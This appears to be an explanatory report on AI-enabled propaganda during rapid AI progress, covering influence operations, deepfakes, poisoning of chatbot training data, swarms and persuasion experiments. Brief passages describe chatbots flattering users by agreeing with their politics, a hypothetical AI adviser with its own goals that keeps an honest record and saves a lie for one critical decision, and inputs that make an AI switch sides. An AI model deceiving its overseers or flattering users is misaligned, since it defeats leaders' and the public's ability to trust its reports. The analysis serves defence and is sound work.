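# Preparing for AI-enabled propaganda during rapid AI progress

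## What AI-enabled propaganda is and why fast progress matters

AI-enabled propaganda is propaganda that people write, translate, target or deliver with the help of artificial intelligence. Most of it relies on language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that can write articles, translate them and hold conversations about them. Other models make images, voices and video. Governments, parties and companies spread propaganda long before these tools existed, and AI matters mainly because it removes some of the limits they faced.

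### The basic terms

Propaganda is organised communication meant to influence a public's beliefs or behaviour to the sender's advantage, whether its content is true or false. The University of Illinois' *What is Propaganda?* collects classic definitions, some broader than others. In 1939, Miller counted any expression deliberately designed to influence others towards a predetermined end. Henderson's 1943 definition also required that the propagandist get the desired response before the target "can deliberate freely". Miller's broader definition is more useful for defence, because a campaign can do harm even when its audience has had plenty of time to think.

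Propaganda can be entirely true. For example, a government that wants voters to approve a new dam in a referendum might pay for an advert that gives correct figures for the jobs and electricity the dam will bring, but leaves out the villages it will flood.

A supporter of the dam then forges a video in which the leader of the opposition takes a bribe. The video is disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread by someone who knows it is. *Information disorder* (Wardle and Derakhshan, 2017), a report for the Council of Europe, instead defines disinformation by the intent to cause harm. It calls falsehoods spread without that intent misinformation, and genuine material spread to do harm malinformation. It is easier to judge whether people know their content is false or misleading than whether they intend harm, since many propagandists sincerely think they are doing good.

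Now suppose the government hires a firm to post the first, truthful advert from 500 accounts that pose as local farmers. This is an influence operation, a coordinated and usually covert campaign by a state, party or firm to shape opinion. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines such operations by their covert or deceptive method, whether or not the message is true. It also points out that some operations aim only to distract people from an unwelcome story, not to persuade them, and for that purpose the quality of each post hardly matters.

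Finally, the government puts a chatbot on its website, clearly labelled as its own. The chatbot argues for the dam, gives its sources and describes the flooded villages to anyone who asks. This is still propaganda, but it persuades honestly. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) uses "persuasion" for any influence that goes through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion, such as the chatbot's, does this openly, with reasons and evidence. Manipulation, such as the forged video, does it by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment.

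The one-sided advert is harder to classify. Jones and Bergen cite the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) also allows that someone can manipulate with accurate information by choosing what to include. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. One influential account treats it as hidden influence, which fits deception well but leaves out nagging and guilt trips, because their targets can hardly miss them.

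A law against falsehood would therefore catch the forged video but miss the fake farmers, while a law against manipulation would need a test that nobody has yet agreed on. Readers also can't rely on the amount of evidence in a text to identify propaganda. Quaranto and Stanley observe in *Propaganda* that it often compels "in the mask of reason", citing an 1896 work of scientific racism packed with statistics. A language model can supply figures for almost any thesis in seconds.

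### What held propaganda back

Before language models, people had to write every propaganda post. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) used press reports about Russian operations to work out what this cost. The Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company behind the best-known campaign around the 2016 US election, advertised jobs in 2014 and 2015 at roughly $3 to $10 an hour. A later outfit, Cyber Front Z, offered $1.41 to $2.78 an hour and expected 200 comments per shift. From such figures, Musser estimated an average cost of 44 cents per post, within a range of 6 cents to $1.91. A language model could produce the same post for between 0.05 and about 2.5 cents.

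Most operators would want a person to check the output. The saving then depends on how many posts a worker can check in the time it takes to write one (*a*) and the share of the model's posts that are good enough to use (*p*). Checking a post costs 1/*a* as much as writing one, and the worker must check 1/*p* posts for each one kept. If the model's fee is negligible, a kept post therefore costs 1/(*a* × *p*) as much as a handwritten one, and the model saves money whenever *a* × *p* is greater than 1. For example, if a worker can check five posts in the time it takes to write one, the operator breaks even when a fifth of the posts are usable. Musser estimated that operators break even when about 25% of posts are usable, and that the largest possible saving is about 70%.

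Those are 2023 prices. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the price of running a model at least as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell about 500-fold in under three years, to around $0.04 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, a dollar buys about 600,000 posts of 40 tokens each, the length Musser assumes. Almost all of the remaining cost is paying the human checker, so the saving grows as models need less checking.

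Hired writers were also a security risk. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues describe a Russian military intelligence front, the Inside Syria Media Center, whose invented journalists plagiarised one another. An editor at a publication that had received their work noticed and started asking questions. People linked to the Internet Research Agency later tried hiring real freelancers who did not know whom they worked for, but the freelancers looked into their employer and the operation collapsed. A model that can write a long article removes the need to plagiarise or to hire freelancers.

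Language was a second limit. Investigators have recognised foreign operators by a misused idiom, a repeated grammatical error, or a backtick typed where a native speaker would put an apostrophe. Operators who lacked fluent writers also pasted identical text across many accounts, which made the accounts easy to find. Language models loosen both constraints. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian operation. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles nearly word for word from a few partisan sites. They then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media, translating where necessary and adding the slant they wanted. Daily output rose to 2.4 times that of the site's busier period before the change, the range of topics widened, and in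 a survey experiment the new articles were as persuasive as the old. Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that something else inside the operation changed at the same time. The operators carelessly published some articles with the model's notes attached, including one about adopting "a cynical tone when discussing the US government".

The benefit varies by language. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports that models still perform much worse in many African languages than in English. This makes it harder to fully automate propaganda in those languages, but small language communities shouldn't rely on it for protection, because an attacker can hire a local speaker, and automatic moderation and fact-checking also work less well in those languages.

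The third limit was time for conversation. A canvasser can listen and answer objections, which a poster can't, but only with one person at a time. Ten minutes with each of ten million voters comes to about 1.7 million hours. That would have taken the roughly 600 people employed by the Internet Research Agency in 2014 nearly a year and a half. A language model can hold those conversations in parallel. In 2023, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues listed the one-to-one chatbot as a tactic that language models might make possible. Models were poor at long dialogue then, but they no longer are.

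Operators face obstacles besides writing content. Musser's estimate covers only the writing, and an operator may spend more on acquiring fake accounts and finding channels that reach people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take the campaign as an example of how cost and slow iteration limit human operators. That may be so, but cheaper writing would not by itself have put the posts in front of more users. People still supply much of the strategy, the local knowledge and the credibility of an established name. As of October 2026, there was no clear evidence that anyone was running influence operations at scale with fully autonomous AI.

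### Why the speed of progress matters

If AI stayed as it is, laws and habits could adapt to it over a decade or two. Whether there will be that much time depends on how AI develops. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. Months or less is fast, one to three years is medium, and anything longer is slow. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI systems that speed up AI research.

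An intelligence explosion would come from a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research that produces better AI. The loop keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation improves its successor by only 50%, the acceleration dies out. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give about even odds that the loop would accelerate. They expect very rapid change in either case, because on their March 2025 figures the research effort that AI could contribute was growing about 25-fold a year, against 4% a year for human researchers.

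To show what this would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 packed into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific is in late 1925 and the first moon landing is in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

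Rapid technological progress is hard to handle because people don't think, learn or negotiate ten times faster when their machines improve. If everything sped up tenfold together, events would follow the same course in a tenth of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe the problem as a century in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions have the same difficulty, since many of them run on fixed schedules. During the Covid pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, even though it was an emergency and everyone was trying to hurry. One possible reason was a rule that it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

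Technology changes faster than the rules and norms that govern it, a mismatch known as the pacing problem. If technical progress became ten times faster, a parliament's four-year term would span forty years' worth of change at the old rate. An electoral law that took two years to pass would regulate tools that were, by the same measure, twenty years out of date.

The problem already exists before takeoff. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, less than three months after its operators adopted AI. That was quick by ordinary standards, but it achieved little. Wack and colleagues note that within months, several similar sites had appeared under the names of other American cities.

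Persuasion may not advance as fast as other fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in fields that researchers can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. Persuasion seems to fall between the two. A developer can measure clicks and stated agreement within hours, and Jones and Bergen cite work in which models' ratings of persuasiveness tracked human ratings fairly well, so some testing could be done without people. But votes and lasting changes of belief take months or years to observe, however much computing power is available. AI could therefore become very good at winning immediate agreement well before anyone knows whether that agreement lasts.

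Defenders would also have better AI, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI will probably be good for human reasoning on balance. But they worry that AI that can disrupt a society's reasoning may arrive before AI that can competently help to govern the disruption.

Election officials and regulators have to prepare for AI-enabled propaganda before they know how fast AI will advance, and they can't prepare for everything at once. They therefore need to answer four questions. Which distinct threats does this propaganda pose? How bad is each threat, judging by experiments and past incidents? Which threats require work now, because the defences take longer to build than the threats may take to arrive? And what should come first, when money and attention are short and AI may advance slowly or very fast?

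## Listing the threats separately

Suppose an election commission can afford one new programme against AI propaganda before the referendum on the dam, and it hires investigators to find fake accounts. They may well expose the 500 invented farmers, but they can do nothing about a forged video that a real politician posts under a real name. They also can't help if the owner of a popular chatbot changes its instructions so that it describes the dam more favourably, since this involves neither fake accounts nor forgery.

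People use "AI propaganda" for all of these, so the phrase doesn't help set priorities. To rank a threat, a defender needs to know who would carry it out, which limit AI removes for them, what they would target, and what would make the damage hard to reverse. Reversibility matters most if AI advances quickly, because there may be no time to repair one mistake before the next.

### Two earlier lists

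Writers on AI risk worried about machine persuasion well before chatbots were persuasive. Wei Dai imagined a system that would produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. Nobody could then join a discussion without risking "their object-level values being hijacked". Wei Dai also listed "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane" among the ways AI could end badly. Memetic warfare is a contest between ideas that spread from person to person.

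Kokotajlo (2020) quoted both warnings in *Persuasion Tools* and thought mass insanity unlikely. The essay, which he labelled speculation, describes six kinds of tool. Analysers test messages on different audiences. Feeders choose what people see, as news feeds and search engines do. Chatbots talk to the target directly, while coaches tell a human persuader what to say. The other two are drugs that make people more suggestible and inputs that make an AI system switch sides. An attacker could find such inputs by experimenting on a stolen copy of the system.

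Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve with them, so that collective reasoning would get somewhat worse without collapsing. Even that would matter, because society would become worse at noticing and solving its other problems, including those that AI causes. Kokotajlo gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools were a more important cause to work on than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

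The essay's subtitle was "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most of what people can do. A reader objected that the essay mostly described people using AI to gain power over other people, or conditions that make other disasters more likely, and Kokotajlo agreed that the subtitle had been a mistake. About a year after the essay, Kokotajlo was also unsure whether chatbots would ever become a big deal. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, which is a reason not to rely on anyone's guess about which tool will matter most.

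*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists effects instead of tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse use "epistemic disruption" for large changes, good or bad, that AI makes in how people and societies reason. They name four harms. One is super-persuasion, in which AI argues so well for false claims that more people believe them. Another is stubbornness, in which people who know that AI can argue for anything stop listening even to good arguments. AI could also help harmful ideologies go viral. Finally, AI research might uncover something important that society then ignores, out of inertia, vested interest or the same stubbornness.

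MacAskill and Moorhouse are optimistic about AI's overall effect on reasoning because AI can check facts and arguments quickly, point out manipulation by other AI systems, and discuss a hard question for as long as someone wants. It can also make forecasts that anyone can later compare with what happened. They may be right, but better reasoning on average wouldn't make up for every loss. For example, better forecasts wouldn't help a town that had already voted because of a forged video.

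Neither list says who would do the harm, which a defender has to know. The table below divides the subject into seven threats.

| Threat | Likely actors | Limit that AI removes | Target | What makes the damage hard to reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Covert networks of AI-run personas | States, parties, firms they hire | The staff it takes to run believable accounts | People's sense of what others think | Fake members gain real trust, and people they drive out of public life may not return |
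| 2. Persuasive one-to-one conversation | Campaigns, companies, movements, fraudsters | The working hours of skilled persuaders | One person's beliefs | Nobody else hears the argument, so nobody answers it |
| 3. Fabricated evidence and the liar's dividend | Campaigns and states, and anyone whom genuine evidence embarrasses | The cost and skill of a convincing forgery | Beliefs about a particular event | People vote or retaliate before anyone can check |
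| 4. Steering what popular chatbots say | Governments, campaigns, chatbot owners | The need to reach each reader separately | The answers people look up | The slant enters trained models and passes for neutral information |
| 5. General distrust | Often nobody, sometimes people who profit from confusion | The effort that once made a good argument a sign of truth | Willingness to listen | People reject the corrections as well |
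| 6. Ideologies optimised to spread and resist correction | Political or religious movements | The slowness of trial and error | Identity and values | Believers learn to explain away contrary evidence |
| 7. Persuasion of decision-makers during takeoff | AI developers, foreign states, insiders, AI systems with goals of their own | The few hours and narrow expertise of a human adviser | A handful of leaders | The decisions themselves may be permanent |

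### Fake crowds and private conversations

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents (programs that can plan and act for themselves) with five abilities. The agents have lasting identities and memories. They coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they say and how they say it. They adapt to people's reactions as they come in, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. If the 500 farmers were a swarm, one of them might remember a neighbour's complaint about a dry well and ask about it a month later.

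Not every network of AI-written accounts is a swarm. In their later paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues describe four levels. At the first, people use AI to write or translate, as the fake American news outlet DC Weekly did. At the second, people direct many personas with distinct identities. At the third, the agents adjust their own messages and targets with less supervision, and at the fourth they revise the campaign's intermediate goals. Because operators still need people for some of the work, Schroeder and colleagues expect teams of people and AI to come before autonomous swarms. A defender who waits for a fully autonomous swarm before acting could therefore miss several years of serious operations.

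A fake crowd works because people reasonably treat other people's agreement as evidence. If 500 people estimate something independently and their errors are random, their average will typically be about 22 times closer to the truth than one person's guess. If one operator writes all 500 opinions, the average is no better evidence than that operator's opinion alone, but it looks just as impressive. Journalists and officials who use social media to gauge public feeling can also mistake the fake crowd for a real one, and the campaign then affects people who never saw the fake posts. Where many people are offline, radio and word of mouth can pass on the message without the clues that might have exposed it.

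Swarms could also harass people. Schroeder and colleagues warn that a journalist or candidate may leave public life before investigators can tell an orchestrated campaign from genuine criticism. Taking down the accounts afterward doesn't reverse that. Platforms have some reason to act, since they lose money if users leave in disgust, but Schroeder and colleagues expect them to keep the fakes at a tolerable level rather than remove them all.

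One-to-one persuasion doesn't require hiding the source, so a government's chatbot could carry an official label and still change many minds. Kokotajlo thought AI systems would have an advantage in data, because they could learn from millions of conversations with similar people, while a person learns only from the conversations of one career. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that there is plenty of money for developing such systems. They estimate that perhaps $10 billion a year is spent on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising, an industry that can quickly test what works.

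It would also be harder to answer. A party's opponents can see and reply to a false claim on a poster, but not to ten million private conversations that may each give a different reason. A ban on persuasive chatbots, however, would also block helpful uses of the same abilities. In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%.

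### Forged evidence and the denial of real evidence

AI lets people forge videos without a film studio, and American campaigns now buy airtime for these videos. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. By October 2026, the project had found 220 AI-generated adverts worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America". Another showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton.

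Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, has reasons to make American elections look bad, but the count comes from the project, which included every AI-generated advert it could identify, whether or not the advert was likely to fool anyone. Many viewers will have taken the Clinton embrace for a cartoon. The danger of a forgery depends more on its timing than on the number of copies. If the video of the opposition leader taking a bribe appears the evening before the referendum, a correction two days later would come too late to affect the vote.

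The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-made. If the opposition leader really had taken the bribe, and someone had filmed it, he could claim the video was fake. He could do this without using AI himself, as long as voters knew that AI can produce such videos.

Efforts to protect people from forgeries can therefore help liars. Suppose that of every 100 damaging videos, 90 are genuine and 10 are forged. If viewers believe all of them, they are wrong 10 times. If a campaign against deepfakes (AI-made images, voices or videos of real people) teaches viewers to reject half of all videos at random, they believe 5 forgeries and dismiss 45 genuine videos, so they are wrong 50 times. The campaign helps only if it teaches people to tell which videos deserve doubt, for example by looking at who published them.

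### Steering what chatbots say

Outsiders can influence a chatbot through the text they put on the web. Developers train models on web text, so material that fills the web also ends up in the models. Many chatbots also search the web when someone asks a question, so a page published yesterday can affect an answer today.

The most thorough evidence about training comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. They collected Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected, and searched a large public training dataset for the same wording. More than 3.1 million of the dataset's Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the articles. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3%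 to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the material.

They then gave Llama 2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), extra training on the scripted news. After 6,400 examples, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. Nobody outside the companies can run that experiment on commercial chatbots, so Waight and colleagues asked the chatbots the same questions in Chinese and English, and found that the Chinese answers were more favourable. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mainly within their own borders, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

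The comparison between countries is only a correlation, but together with the training experiment it is strong evidence that state media shapes models' answers. The pattern also held when Waight and colleagues repeated three of their studies on the newest models. They believe the influence has so far been unintentional, so governments may not yet have tried very hard to shape the answers.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers filtered Russian propaganda out of its training data, describes the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently for AI systems rather than people to read. In a 2025 audit that the paper cites, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's falsehoods in about a third of their responses.

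A later test is more encouraging. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports on an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The testers asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had recently spread. The chatbots corrected the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, and they left a falsehood unchallenged less often than a page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary results.

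The two audits used different questions, so comparing them can't show whether chatbots have improved. NPR also tested only in English, where Waight and colleagues would expect Chinese state media to cause the least trouble. A working paper by Wack that NPR cites found more errors where dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Famous events attract fact-checkers, so defenders should worry more about subjects that few people have published on.

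Local elections are one such subject, and American political groups are studying what chatbots say about candidates. In June 2026 Run for Something (2026), which recruits progressive candidates for state and local office, announced CampSight, a tool that tracks what chatbots say about a candidate and recommends ways to change it. The news site Stocktonia reports that the tool runs chats in real browser sessions to show what a voter would see. Run for Something had already used it to analyse more than 300,000 conversations. Xinhua reports that the right-leaning Center for Campaign Innovation has studied which sources chatbots cite about candidates. Xinhua also reports a survey in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race, although only 1% called it their most credible source.

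A candidate who corrects a false date of birth helps everyone, but one who fills the web with flattering pages is doing something closer to the one-sided advert for the dam, except that voters never see who paid for it. States United, an American group that works on elections, found that Wikipedia was the dominant source for chatbots' answers about candidates, so its volunteer editors now also protect the accuracy of what chatbots tell voters. The group also found that ChatGPT's rate of checkable errors fell from 8.2% to zero between autumn 2025 and winter 2026. But ChatGPT still gave incomplete lists of candidates for nearly 90% of the group's questions about governors' races, and checking the facts in an answer won't reveal that a candidate is missing.

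A chatbot's owners can change it directly, so they don't need to plant sources. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to mention a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa to users who had asked about other things. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission. The change was clumsy and easy for users to notice.

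A smaller change is much harder to interpret. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two versions of Grok on abortion, using a scale on which 0 was the most anti-abortion answer. When Grok 3 took a position, it tended to agree with the user, scoring 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Five months later, Grok 4.3 scored between 3.9 and 4.7 with liberals but still accommodated conservatives. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended this or it was a side effect of some other change in training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that users will prefer honest models, so competition will favour them. Grok 3's habit of agreeing with both sides suggests that competition may instead favour models that tell users they are right, since people like to hear that too.

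Governments can do the same by regulating developers. Waight and colleagues note that answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, closely match the Chinese government's political preferences. *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, an essay prompted by the Grok incident, accepts that owners will always build some values into their models but objects to owners hiding those values. That seems right, since readers can allow for a chatbot's declared point of view as they can for a newspaper's.

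How easily anyone can undo the damage depends on the route. Companies can fix bad search results within days. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. An owner can reverse a changed instruction even faster if someone notices it. Damage done through training is harder to undo. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily remove the influence of particular texts without making the whole model worse.

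### Distrust and ideologies that resist correction

People who expect manipulation may stop listening. Kokotajlo's essay quotes a reply to Wei Dai in which the writer Benquo asked whether most people already live in a world where taking arguments at face value is "a security vulnerability". Such people would ignore clever arguments and look for signs that the speaker belongs to their own group.

Each person who does this may be acting sensibly. Suppose that, before AI, someone could produce a convincing case for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A listener who began undecided and heard a convincing case should have become 80% confident. If AI raises those figures to 95% and 90%, the same listener should end up only 51% confident. The case is as convincing as before, but it no longer says much about whether the claim is true. (The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever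 AI helps falsehoods more than it helps truths.)

Distrust harms everyone with something true to say. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to retreat to private groups, or to judge sources by fame, follower counts and verification badges, which would favour celebrities and politicians over ordinary citizens. People might also accuse real users of being bots. Some propagandists may welcome exposure, because news of a fake campaign spreads doubt about genuine ones. A better outcome is also possible, since people could turn to professional journalists and other sources that have something to lose by lying. Distrust does lasting harm mainly when it extends to those sources, because then no trusted source is left to correct the record.

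Ideologies pose nearly the opposite problem, which is that people believe too firmly. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that harmful ideas have often lasted without AI. The false story that Jews murdered Christians for their blood survived for centuries, and belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. Some ideologies teach believers to reinterpret any evidence against them. Until now ideologies have developed by slow trial and error, and beliefs that ruined their holders tended to die out. AI could search deliberately for the versions that spread best, and in a rich, automated society false beliefs might do their holders less harm.

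Kokotajlo thought that movements would use persuasion tools on outsiders and also on their own members, to make the members more loyal. He predicted in the essay that there would be fewer and stronger ideologies. A reader suggested that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, and Kokotajlo agreed that this could be the better description. Another reader doubted that AI would bring strange new beliefs to power, since the ideas people find most attractive are probably common already. Kokotajlo replied that ideas need time to adapt to new technology, and that the technology might change too fast for today's mix of ideas to show which ones would succeed later.

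This threat has the weakest evidence of the seven. Some ideologies have resisted correction for centuries, but nobody has shown that AI can design one that does. The threat belongs on the list because argument would be a poor remedy if it did happen; MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that it took a war to defeat fascism.

### Advising the people who decide

During takeoff, a few ministers, generals and company heads may make decisions with effects that last for decades, with AI systems as their main advisers. For example, a minister might have two days to decide whether to let a company put its newest model in charge of the national power grid. Her AI adviser has been right for months about budgets, storms and strikes, so when it recommends approval, she might approve even though she can't follow its reasons.

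It isn't clear that anyone has persuaded the minister. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna discusses a person who adopts a political commentator's opinion merely on learning what it is. McKenna thinks the commentator has influenced that person but not persuaded them, because persuading someone requires making a case to them. The minister is in much the same position. She defers to a competent adviser, as ministers have always done, and that may be the most reasonable thing to do, since she can't judge the question herself.

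On this view, the danger is that the adviser may not deserve the minister's trust, and its skill with words hardly matters. Human experts often exaggerate the dangers in their own field, and democracies have survived them, which is some reason for calm. But ministers can usually consult a rival human expert and do most of the thinking themselves. An AI adviser might also summarise the objections, choose which reports the minister reads, and advise every other department, so any fault in it would affect all of them at once. A second AI system might catch the error, unless it shares the fault or the minister prefers the adviser that has served her well.

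Past accuracy protects the minister less than it seems to. If an adviser lied at random and 200 checked answers contained no lie, the minister could be about 95% confident that it lied less than 1.5% of the time. But an adviser that lied only about the power grid would have the same record if none of those answers concerned the grid. Someone who had tampered with the model, or a model with goals of its own, would have a strong reason to save the lie for a decision that mattered.

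This threat is therefore mostly misplaced deference. It also involves persuasion when the adviser selects the evidence, because the minister then reaches her own conclusion from accurate but one-sided reports, like the voters who saw the advert for the dam. The distinction affects what a defender should test, because an experiment that measures how far a model can shift opinions won't show whether it is honest about the one question on which a lie would be useful.

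Leaders could also trust AI advice too little. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials already choose advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology, and may follow only the AI advice they like. A minister who trusted no AI at all would avoid being manipulated by it, but she would have to decide about the power grid in two days without its help.

### Better persuasion or more of it

McKenna finds it alarmist to warn, as the philosopher Luciano Floridi has, of "hyper-persuasion", in which AI becomes far more persuasive than people. Political persuasion usually has small effects, because people are good at noticing when someone may not have their interests at heart, and there may be a ceiling on how persuadable they are. McKenna worries instead about the quantity of AI persuasion and about who can afford to produce it. A few powerful actors could come to supply most of the arguments a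 society uses to discuss its problems, which would be troubling even if every argument were honest and the cause were good, such as vaccination.

Listing the threats separately has two difficulties. First, small differences in quality can become large differences in quantity. Kokotajlo thought it would be a big deal if a tool made ideas spread just 10% better. If people pass on one message 10% more often than its rival in each round of sharing, then after 20 rounds it is reaching almost seven times as many people as the rival, provided there are still new people to reach. Second, quantity alone may achieve little because people have limited attention, as the Internet Research Agency's narrow reach in 2016 suggests.

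Another threat is control over a channel that people already use. The owner of a popular chatbot doesn't need more or better messages, because millions of people already come to it with questions. McKenna's argument is strongest for this threat. It also applies to fake crowds, where one operator's advantage comes from passing for many people. It is weaker for private conversation and for ideologies. Those two threats could be among the worst on the list if AI is much better than a competent canvasser, but if it is no better, they amount to a cheaper version of ordinary politics.

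## Measuring how persuasive AI is today

Researchers have found that in typed conversations, AI shifts people's stated opinions nearly twice as far as professional canvassers do, apparently because it can fit more information into the same few minutes. Most of the effect fades within a year, and a chatbot has very little of this effect when it has to slip its arguments into conversations about other things.

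### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can win support for the dam. They ask 2,000 people how strongly they agree, from 0 to 100, that the government should build it. They then randomly assign each person to one of two groups. The first group talks to a chatbot that argues for the dam. The second, the control group, talks to a chatbot about something unrelated, such as the weather. Then everyone rates the statement again. If the first group now averages 62 and the control group 50, the persuasive effect is 12 percentage points. To compare AI with people, the researchers add a third group that talks to a human persuader.

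Researchers need the control group because participants' ratings can drift even when nobody argues with them. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was easier to persuade from the start.

A 12-point effect is an average, so everyone might have moved 12 points, or a quarter of the group might have moved 48 points and the rest not at all. It also doesn't mean that 12% of people changed sides. Someone who moves from 10 to 22 still opposes the dam, while someone who moves from 45 to 57 now supports it.

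Some researchers count supporters instead, which can produce a larger number from the same conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued with Americans about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. One conversation moved people by about half a point on a five-point scale, or 12% of the scale's length. When the researchers sorted answers to one of the questions into support and non-support, the conversation had moved 21% of people to the chatbot's side, relative to the control group. Two chatbots may therefore be equally persuasive even if one paper reports an effect of 21 points and another reports 12.

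### AI against skilled persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of AI with people. It covers four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the work. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data.

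The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. Participants exchanged typed messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The AI was one of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and was instructed to persuade by supplying information.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried hard to find people who were more persuasive than the AI. They began with ordinary users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Then they held a four-round tournament among 1,154 other Prolific users and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. They also recruited elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four had been world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to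 £1,000. The last group was professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

Finally, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point.

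| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Prolific users | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's own effect was 13 or 14 points, depending on which experiments are combined. The last row comes from a slightly different calculation, in which the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching. Coaching therefore closed about a third of the gap, though the debaters' own improvement was only one point and could have been chance. After allowing for luck, none of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments matched the AI's average. Among participants who began on the opposing side, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting its position,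 compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

These differences are large, but far from mind control. AI was about one and a half times as persuasive as a champion debater, and about half of the people who opposed its position before talking to it still didn't support it afterward.

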